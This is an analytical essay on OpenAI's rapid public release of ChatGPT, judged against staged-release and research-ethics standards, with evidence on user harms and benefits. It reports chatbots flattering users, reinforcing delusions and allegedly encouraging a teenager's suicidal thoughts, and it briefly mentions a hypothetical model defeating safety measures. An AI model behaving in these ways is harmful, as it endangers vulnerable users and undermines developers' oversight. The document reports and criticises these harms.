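OpenAI launched ChatGPT almost nine months after describing this procedure, but did not start with a small user base. It went straight from the trial with about 50 friends and family members to the public launch, with no stage at which it could study the first 50,000 users, change the system and decide whether to admit more.

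OpenAI said in *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) that there was "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it released systems "cautiously and gradually" to a "steadily broadening group of people". This fairly describes the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI spent more than six months making safer before offering it to paying ChatGPT subscribers, with wider access to follow. It does not fit ChatGPT itself, whose audience grew about as fast as people could sign up.

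In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and said that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI no longer presented a small user base as the normal first step, though it said it might restrict a model to trusted users if the risks became unacceptable. It also acknowledged that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones, which weakens the premise that lessons carry over.

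ChatGPT was only slightly more capable than related models that developers already used, but it reached vastly more people. In its 2025 post, OpenAI called the release a "Rorschach test". People who expected sudden progress towards AGI saw the release as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. But someone can expect AI to improve gradually and still think that ChatGPT's audience grew too fast.

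### The dispute over GPT-2's history

In the 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its earlier caution to a belief it had since given up, that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can prepare only by practising, so they treat present systems with more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI said it had taken this approach with GPT-2. It argued that in a continuous world, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

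OpenAI seems to have softened this passage after publishing it. In his AI newsletter post *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version in which OpenAI called the caution "disproportionate" and said it "didn't release" GPT-2. In the current version, OpenAI calls the caution "outsized" and says it "initially" didn't release the model.

Brundage, who had since left OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

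The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage, who was also defending his own work. In the announcement, OpenAI justified its decision by the risk of fake news, spam and similar abuse, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. But Brundage slightly simplifies how the release happened. In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It did not switch to a staged release until May, as MIT Technology Review reported that summer. OpenAI's account is also partly true, because the company did treat GPT-2 to some extent as practice for more powerful models. But practising on a weak model makes just as much sense if progress is gradual.

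Brundage also thought the passage set up "a burden of proof" for future decisions, under which a company would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern, and would otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

This objection exposes a difficulty in the argument. If laboratories cannot foresee how a system will fail, they will rarely have strong evidence of danger before they release it. A rule that blocked releases only on such evidence would therefore allow almost all of them, and would give developers more freedom the less they knew. But a rule that demanded proof of safety might prevent a developer from ever releasing anything. OpenAI's 2022 procedure largely avoided both problems. Starting with a few users requires only enough evidence to justify exposing them, and what happens to them is evidence for or against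 the next step.

OpenAI did not explicitly adopt the rule that Brundage feared. In the same post it said that the best time to act was before risks fully materialised, and Nolan notes that Brundage praised most of what OpenAI wrote. There are also reasons to be sceptical of forecasts of harm. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024 and wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI risks do come true at some point, but that people have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark was warning against basing government policy on such forecasts. A wrong forecast can do much less harm when it affects only one company's release, and with GPT-2 the harm was mainly a nine-month delay.

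### Knowing when to stop

Mowshowitz accepted that releasing models was helpful on balance for the time being, given proper precautions. He mainly disagreed with the premise that progress is gradual. He argued that AI goes through "phase changes", after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were plausible examples, and that the most important changes were still to come. A future model might gain the ability to defeat its developer's safety measures just as it became capable of much greater harm. Developers who respond only to effects they have already observed will respond to such a change too late.

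He concluded that releasing models in this way is worthwhile only if developers also learn from it "when to stop". On this view, a long run of harmless releases does not show that the next one will be harmless. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, similarly told Nolan that the method works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems might differ greatly from their predecessors.

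OpenAI has a good answer to part of this. A phase change can still happen in a model that is kept private, but fewer people are in a position to notice it, and the public later has to adjust to several changes at once. More frequent releases would make each step smaller. OpenAI can also show that it sometimes holds a model back. In September 2026 it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before its release to outsiders.

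These decisions show that OpenAI is willing to stop, but they are weak evidence that developers learn from public use when to stop. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had the model. Experience with earlier models may have helped it recognise the fault and take it seriously, but a developer that relied on testing and limited access could have made the same decision.

Mowshowitz also thought that OpenAI had left out the largest effects of releasing ChatGPT. The release set off a rush of investment in language models, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. It could also get other developers into the habit of releasing models as soon as they were ready. These effects don't depend on whether AI improves gradually or suddenly, but they matter to the argument because faster development leaves less time to apply each lesson. Mowshowitz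 believed that OpenAI released models primarily for business reasons, and that the safety case also favored release for now "essentially" by coincidence.

### Four conditions

Both the argument and the objections to it suggest a test for particular releases. What a developer learns can justify exposing the public to an unmeasured system if four conditions hold:

1. The failures are small and reversible.
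2. Someone who is able to act can see them.
3. The developer applies the lesson before the next release.
4. The developer could not have learned the same thing by exposing fewer people.

A release that fails one of these conditions might still be worthwhile because people find the product useful. But its makers would then have to defend it as useful, since what they learn from it would not be enough to justify exposing the public to the risks.

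The first condition comes from the premise that early failures are small. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, so Mowshowitz thought developers could release such "closed" models more aggressively than models with published weights. But a developer can lose that control sooner than it planned. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI meant to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Withdrawing or correcting a model also does not undo harm already done. Someone may follow a chatbot's bad medical advice before the company corrects the model. And a failure that is minor for each user can be serious in total if millions of people experience it.

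The second condition is needed because real use can reveal a fault only if somebody notices it. OpenAI could not monitor people who had downloaded GPT-2, so its failure to find strong evidence of misuse in 2019 was only mildly reassuring. It could monitor what developers did with GPT-3 through its API, but Brundage and his colleagues still wondered in 2022 what kinds of incidents they might be failing to detect. The people who notice a problem may be unable to fix it or reluctant to report it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access to a model. Outside auditors would then have less reason to fear that the developer would cut off their access for publishing unflattering results.

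The third condition concerns time. The "next release" has to include the next large group of users as well as the next model, because a known fault affects new users as much as it affected the first ones. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, which left time for some of that research. ChatGPT went from one million users to about 30 million in roughly two months, so researchers who began a two-month study in its first week would have finished after most of those users had arrived.

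The fourth condition is needed because the limits of laboratory testing do not show that a developer has to involve the whole public. A trial could be any size in between. In the earlier example, a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. The expected number of people harmed rises in proportion to the number of users, but the probability of at least one case levels off. If each user's risk is independent, that probability reaches 95% at about 30,000 users, of whom about three would be harmed. A release to 30 million would raise it to practically 100%, but about 3,000 people would be harmed.

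Real trials would often need to be larger than this, because one case seldom shows that a chatbot caused the harm. If a harm affects one user in a million, a trial would need about three million users to have the same 95% chance of seeing a case. Some effects show up only when users are compared with non-users, and for these a careful study of a few thousand people may reveal more than complaints from 30 million.

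The condition is hardest to apply to the premise about society. OpenAI could find a fault in its model through a trial with 30,000 volunteers, but such a trial would probably not lead many schools to rethink their exams or legislatures to revise their laws. If adaptation requires widespread personal experience, some of the exposure is unavoidable. The other three conditions then apply to schools and governments as well as the developer, so all of them have to notice the problems and respond before many more people are affected.

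## Were the users test subjects?

OpenAI used ChatGPT's first users to test its model without testing how the model affected them. The users took some of the risks that trial participants take, but nobody was running a trial that could have measured those risks.

### What an experiment on people requires

The rules for research on human beings come mainly from medicine. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes how these rules apply when doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. The research question must be worth answering, and there must be no safer way to answer it. Researchers must explain the risks, obtain consent and let volunteers leave at any time. An independent committee checks the plan before anyone joins. Many trials also have a stopping rule, which sets in advance the results that would end the trial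 early.

OpenAI wanted users to help it find the model's strengths and weaknesses, but it was not trying to find out, for example, whether students who used ChatGPT would become worse at writing without it.

The intervention was ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered to anyone who opened an account. The release had no comparison group, so even a careful record of what happened to users could not have shown how much of it ChatGPT caused.

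Users partly consented. They chose to sign up for something labelled a research preview, and the launch post warned them about some of the known risks. OpenAI announced no independent review of the plan, and by Helen Toner's account even its board did not know about the launch in advance. The company could switch ChatGPT off at any time, but it never said what would make it do so.

Under the American rules that Sen and colleagues cite, a review committee can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and would be impracticable without the waiver. The researchers should also give people further information afterwards where appropriate. ChatGPT would probably not have met these conditions. Nobody had measured the risk or could show that it was minimal, and OpenAI could easily have put a consent form on the registration page.

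None of this means that OpenAI broke the rules for research. In the United States, those rules mainly cover studies that the federal government funds or that companies use to win approval for medical products.

### Society as a laboratory

Some sociologists and philosophers define experiments more broadly. In *Society as a laboratory* (1994), Krohn and Weyer argued that scientists are free to make mistakes because a laboratory contains the consequences. If people can learn how a technology behaves only by using it, the public suffers the consequences. Krohn and Weyer called such launches "implicit experiments" because the people responsible present them as applications of knowledge that science has already verified.

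One of their examples is dioxin, a poison that formed as a by-product in some weedkillers. The German manufacturer Boehringer traced a skin disease among its workers to dioxin, and in 1957 it wrote to other manufacturers about the danger and a safer production method. The American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Over the next decade or so, much of the evidence about dioxin's effects came from workers, customers and the American use of the weedkillers in the Vietnam War.

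OpenAI, by contrast, described its public release of ChatGPT as research. It later used this description to defend itself before Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that closed the investigation, OpenAI said that it had released ChatGPT to advance AI research, promote responsible use and gather feedback from a varied group of users, and that it had not planned or expected a major consumer service.

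Krohn and Weyer counted a risky launch as an experiment only if it had hypotheses about what would happen, a situation set up to test them, some way of observing the effects, and an organised research process connected to scientific institutions. ChatGPT's release roughly fits this definition as a test of the model, because OpenAI's researchers expected faults, collected users' feedback and conversations, and used them to improve the system. OpenAI had no such study of the effects on people in place, so the release does not fit as a test of those effects. Krohn and Weyer preferred to call changes without organised research "hazardous evolutionary changes". But they allowed different people to supply the parts of an experiment, so ChatGPT's release came closer to being one when outside researchers began to measure its effects.

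The philosopher Peter Kroes argued in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2016) that introducing a technology into society differs from an ordinary experiment in the natural sciences, because nobody stands outside the system and controls it. This is only partly true of ChatGPT. OpenAI can change the model for every user at once, so it has far more control than the builder of a dam. But it could not control how schools and employers responded, and it chose not to limit how many people signed up.

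### Van de Poel's conditions

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel asks when it is acceptable to experiment on society in this way. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. By this standard, Google Glass, a computer worn as glasses, was experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not.

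Van de Poel starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily but do not know its effects. By the time they know, society may depend on it too much to change it. Van de Poel's solution is to introduce the technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. OpenAI describes iterative deployment in much the same way, so his framework is a fair standard for judging it.

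He drew on three codes for research on people: the Declaration of Helsinki, the American Common Rule and the Nuremberg Code, which followed the Nazi experiments. He grouped their articles under four principles: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and act justly. He then adapted them to technologies that have no single experimenter and whose risks may be unknown, which gave him sixteen conditions.

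Van de Poel asks developers to use every other reasonable means of learning about the risks before releasing a technology. OpenAI had done some red teaming and a small trial, but it could have run a larger one. He also asks developers to monitor the risks while protecting privacy. OpenAI had access to conversations and feedback, but bad answers are easier to spot in these than slow changes in users. Finally, developers should contain harm as far as they reasonably can. OpenAI filtered some harmful content, but its launch post mentioned no safeguard against excessive use.

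ChatGPT comes closer to meeting the condition that developers must be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so it can change or withdraw it, and in April 2025 it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

Of Van de Poel's conditions, OpenAI most clearly failed the one about scale. He wants developers to expand deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more along the way, but OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone at once. Fast growth also makes it harder to meet his condition that a technology should stay easy to change or replace. The backlash that led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o is a small example of Collingridge's dilemma. He also says that an experiment should not weaken society's ability to cope with surprises, but nobody could have judged in 2022 whether ChatGPT would do so.

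Van de Poel's main condition for doing good is that people can reasonably expect the technology to benefit society. ChatGPT easily meets this condition, since developers had already built hundreds of applications on related models. Van de Poel also wants a clear division of responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. In practice, OpenAI was responsible for all three, and no outsider had a duty to check whether ChatGPT was harming its users.

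Van de Poel asks that developers inform people, that a democratically legitimate body approve the experiment, and that the people in it can influence it and withdraw. He does not require every affected person to consent. Developers often cannot identify all of them, and a single refusal could block something that would benefit many others. If the risks are unknown, nobody has the information needed for informed consent. OpenAI informed its users in part, but no democratically legitimate body approved the launch. Users could complain and rate answers, which gave them some influence as customers. They could also stop using ChatGPT, but a teacher could not withdraw from its effects on her pupils' homework.

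The justice conditions require extra protection for vulnerable people, a fair distribution of benefits and hazards, and compensation for irreversible harm. Free access to ChatGPT spread its benefits widely, but OpenAI did not check users' ages at launch, and it announced no plan to compensate people whom the chatbot harmed.

Van de Poel says that stronger moral reasons can override his conditions, and that people should not treat them as a checklist. In ChatGPT's case, the condition about scale matters most, because OpenAI's other failures would have affected far fewer people if it had admitted users slowly.

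### How a medicine reaches the public

A new medicine usually reaches people in stages of roughly these sizes:

| Stage | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Find a safe dose |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | See whether the drug seems to work and look for side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Compare its benefits and harms with a placebo or existing treatment |
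| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Detect rare and long-term harms |

OpenAI's trial with friends and family was about the size of a phase 1 trial, and its next step was the public launch.

Some harms from medicines are also discovered only after release, because even a phase 3 trial can miss rare ones. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval. But patients have two protections that ChatGPT's users did not have. By the time a drug is approved, a regulator has usually seen a comparison between people who took it and people who did not, and the manufacturer must by law report serious side effects.

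The comparison with drugs is limited, because a company can change software within hours but cannot alter pills that patients have already swallowed. On 20 March 2023, for example, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. A user reported it within hours, and OpenAI fixed it the same day. But quick fixes help only once somebody has noticed a problem, and a user who is slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot may not notice anything to report. Frequent changes also make long trials less useful, because by the time a three-year study ended, its results would describe a model that few people still used.

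Most ChatGPT users also face little physical danger. Someone who wants a recipe does not need the protection that a patient taking a new drug needs, and making her wait several years would have deprived her of something useful. The danger is greater for a minority, and drug trials have safeguards for such people that OpenAI lacked. Doctors can keep people who are likely to react badly out of early trials, and they control the dose. OpenAI let each user decide how long to talk to ChatGPT, despite signs of very heavy use in its own small trial.

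### What users agreed to

In Europe, data protection law gave users some of the rights that research subjects have. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest", before it processes personal data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports about the ChatGPT bug of 20 March 2023. On 30 March, four months after ChatGPT's launch, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy.

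In a press release reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, said that OpenAI did not tell people about its use of their data and appeared to have no legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave inaccurate information about people and that OpenAI had no way to check users' ages. IRIS Legal Observations reported that OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

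According to the Garante's later decision, OpenAI at the time published its privacy policy only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. The policy did not clearly state that OpenAI trained its models on users' conversations. It contained no information for people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data OpenAI had collected from the web.

OpenAI and its lawyers started to document a legal basis on 11 January 2023, six weeks after the launch, and finished a first draft on 24 February. OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not apply to it until people in the EU discovered the preview and used it as a service. The Garante held that the law applied from launch day.

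Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the regulator's terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its use of data before people registered, check their ages, and let them object to the use of their data and ask for corrections. It also had to choose either consent or legitimate interest as its legal basis for training on users' data. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, which allowed it to train on conversations without asking first, with an opt-out for users. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April.

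A user can opt out of having OpenAI train on her conversations, but she still talks to the same model and is exposed to the same unmeasured effects. To avoid those effects, she has to stop using ChatGPT.

Children had even less protection. OpenAI meant ChatGPT for people aged 13 or over and required parental consent for those under 18, but it did not check either at launch. From April 2023 it asked new users in Italy for their date of birth, which a child could easily invent. That autumn it hired Yoti, an age-checking company, to verify ages there. Users could scan an identity document, use a credit card or take a selfie, from which Yoti estimated their age with an average error of 1.79 years, so a 12-year-old could easily pass. This was still a stronger check than a typed birthday, but OpenAI introduced it only in Italy, almost a year after the launch, and because a regulator had ordered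 it.

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

The court ruled only on whether the Garante had the authority to impose the fine, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. For OpenAI, that has been the Irish authority since February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then, but the court held that it should have transferred the whole case. It presumably now falls to the Irish authority to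 decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, describes this as the only GDPR fine imposed for the launch of a generative AI system. It finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement during the launch period. No fine over OpenAI's first few months in Europe has so far survived in court.

### Two small studies

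Koko, a company that offered mental health support, tested replies generated by GPT-3 on thousands of its users in January 2023, while ChatGPT was gaining tens of millions of users. One of Koko's founders described the trial on Twitter and drew heavy criticism. *Shaping the Emerging Norms of Using Large Language Models in Social Computing Research* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2023) recounts that people questioned how Koko had obtained consent and whether it should test an unproven technology on real users at all. The founder later said that users had known a bot was helping to write the messages, but this did not settle all the concerns.

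From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without revealing that AI wrote the comments. For some comments, they used other language models to infer a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and then tailored the argument to that person. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the accounts claimed a personal or professional identity in 43% of them. Some accounts posed as rape survivors or therapists. The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning.

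This criticism applies only partly to ChatGPT, because its users knew that they were talking to a machine. The Reddit users did not know that, or that they were in a study. The Koko trial is a closer comparison because, according to Koko's founder, its users also knew that a bot was involved. Critics still asked whether Koko should have tested GPT-3 on people who needed support. People also bring personal troubles to ChatGPT, on a far larger scale, and OpenAI does not need research consent for those conversations.

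Part of the difference is that Koko and the Zurich team were visibly running experiments. People can ask a researcher who compares two groups what she expected to find and who approved the study. A company that gives everyone the same chatbot seems only to be offering a service, even if it knows less about the risks than the researcher does. This can discourage careful research, because a company that measures its product's effects on people may attract more criticism than one that doesn't.

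### Ordinary products do not need research consent

Defenders of the release can reply that companies have never needed research consent to launch an ordinary product. A newspaper can redesign its front page and watch what people read. If every change like this needed an ethics committee's approval, people would lose many harmless improvements and gain little protection. Chatbot users can also judge much of what they get and leave if they dislike it.

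Van de Poel considers the argument that companies should be free to introduce technologies as long as they don't harm others. He answers that an experimental technology could always cause unknown harm, so people should at least have reason to expect some benefit from it. People did have reason to expect some benefit from ChatGPT.

The reply is therefore a good argument against the idea that OpenAI owed every user a medical-style consent form. Such a form would have told them little, because OpenAI did not know the most important risks either. But the reply does not justify ignoring the other safeguards. OpenAI could have admitted users more slowly, checked their ages and studied how ChatGPT affected them, without treating each sign-up as enrolment in a medical trial.

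Ordinary products also usually resemble earlier ones. A carmaker launching a new model has a century of experience with how cars injure people, and it must meet safety standards based on that experience. Nobody had comparable experience with a fluent chatbot that millions of people could talk to about anything. OpenAI can also less plausibly claim than most companies that it was only launching a product, because it called ChatGPT a research preview and justified early release partly by what it expected to learn.

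## What harm and what benefit did users experience?

Some people came to serious harm while using chatbots, and many more got help with ordinary tasks, but no one has a reliable estimate of either total. OpenAI's figures cover the most people, but they count warning signs rather than injuries. The largest trial of emotional effects that OpenAI took part in lasted only four weeks. Lawsuits describe the worst outcomes in detail but give little indication of how common they are. There is good evidence that chatbots help with particular tasks, but much weaker evidence that they improve people's lives as a whole.

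### Signs of distress among weekly users

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published almost three years after the launch, the company estimated how often conversations contained signs of three kinds of trouble. Sam Altman had recently claimed 800 million weekly users, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, and ChatGPT's consumer users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. Together these figures give rough totals:

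| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Users per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

One user can show several of these signs, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The suicide figure for messages also includes passing or implicit thoughts, while the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent.

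OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible symptoms, whatever they were asking for, though Windows Central described the 560,000 as people turning to the chatbot for mental health help. The count doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since someone may have been ill for years before opening an account, and may get a reply that helps. The figures also leave out anyone who got worse without typing anything that OpenAI's system recognised.

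False alarms make the totals even less certain. Suppose that 0.05% of users are planning suicide, and that a detection system catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would correctly flag 320,000 people and wrongly flag about 800,000. The total would be close to OpenAI's 1.2 million, but more than two-thirds of it would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said that its estimates might change materially, but it did not give its system's error rates in the post.

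Rates in the general population are only a rough comparison for OpenAI's figures, and they can't show whether ChatGPT makes suicidal planning, psychosis or mania more or less common. In the United States, 3.7 million adults, about 1.4% of the total, made a suicide plan in 2023, according to the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health. If each person's planning lasted one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide at any given time, and if it lasted six weeks, about 0.16% would be. OpenAI's 0.15% is near the upper figure, but it covers users worldwide, and only those who mentioned their intentions to a chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia. That is over four times OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania, though many people with schizophrenia have no acute symptoms in a given week. There is no earlier rate of emotional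 attachment to chatbots to compare with.

The number of people in distress who received a bad answer would be a better measure of harm, but OpenAI reported only relative changes. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable responses in these areas by 65% to 80%. It also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The updated model responded as OpenAI wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the version it replaced. OpenAI chose conversations on which models were likely to fail, so this doesn't mean that the older model mishandled 73% of real ones. But the older model had been ChatGPT's default since August, and it did badly in situations where a bad reply could matter most.

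### A four-week trial

In March 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI reported a randomised trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). With an ethics board's approval, they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups of roughly 109 people, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants chose their own topics, some received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and some received an impersonal one.

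Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. On average, loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused them.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's most worrying result, but the researchers did not randomly assign how much time people spent with ChatGPT, so the extra time may not have caused it. People who were becoming lonelier for some other reason may have turned to the chatbot more often. The influence could also run both ways, if lonely people talked to ChatGPT and then saw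 less of their friends.

The comparisons between the assigned groups are stronger evidence, and some favoured the more human-like versions. People assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text with the same daily use. Longer use weakened these advantages, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Participants given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

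Even these comparisons need care because the voice changed how long people talked. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 minutes with the expressive voice. If longer use makes people lonelier, an engaging voice could do harm by keeping them talking, and comparing people at equal use leaves out some of that harm.

The effects were small, but participants used ChatGPT for an average of only 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. The trial lasted four weeks, which is too short to show whether a mild habit becomes a dependency over a year, or whether the effects fade as the novelty wears off. It was also too small to detect rare harms. If 0.15% of people become heavily attached to ChatGPT, we would expect one or two in a group of 981.

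The trial tested different forms of chatbot use more than two years after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone. Almost half of the participants had already been using ChatGPT's text version at least a few times a week.

### Delusions and dependence

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering model or a less flattering one. Those who got the flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace with the other person. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the models at random, this is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgement in the short term, though it doesn't show that flattery causes delusions.

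*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, examined about 1.5 million conversations with the company's own chatbot, Claude. An automated classifier found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly one conversation in 1,300. Users tended to rate conversations with this kind of potential more favourably than others, so a company that relied on ratings could easily miss the problem. The researchers judged only the conversations and did not follow users to find out what they came to believe or do.

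Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who had warned about delusions in 2023, and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found a few dozen whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The records do not show how common such harm is among chatbot users, and the search probably missed cases because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots. Some patients might also have talked to chatbots about delusions that were already growing, so the chatbots may not have made them worse.

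The studies indicate that chatbots sometimes reinforce false beliefs and that people often like this. Researchers have not established how many people develop delusions they would otherwise have avoided.

### The death cases

The first widely reported case of a user's death involved Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that he had formed a deep relationship with the company's chatbots and withdrawn from his family, and that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, 2026).

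The suit also named Character.AI's founders and Google, which had hired them back. Google replied that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google had never helped design or manage its model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to continue and said she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage.

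In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes a description of the agreement as a "mediated settlement in principle", which still had to be finalised. The parties did not disclose its terms. Tech Justice Law, a legal group representing plaintiffs, still listed the case as active in February. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection and put itself up for sale in October, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) described the suit as settled. Because of the settlement, no jury will decide what part the chatbots played in Setzer's death.

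The leading case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, defective product design and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also claim OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

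OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company said in its answer to the complaint that Raine had broken its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice on suicide. It also said that he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively, and it gave the court fuller records, which are sealed. The family's lawyer called the company's answer disturbing. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to handle such cases with "care, transparency, and respect".

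Earlier suicidal thoughts matter to the question of cause but do not settle it, because a chatbot could still make an existing danger worse. OpenAI's argument about misuse is weaker. It called Raine's use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable", among other things, less than a month after estimating that 0.15% of users, more than a million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Even if OpenAI did not have that estimate when he died, 0.15% is far too many for a company to treat such conversations as freak events.

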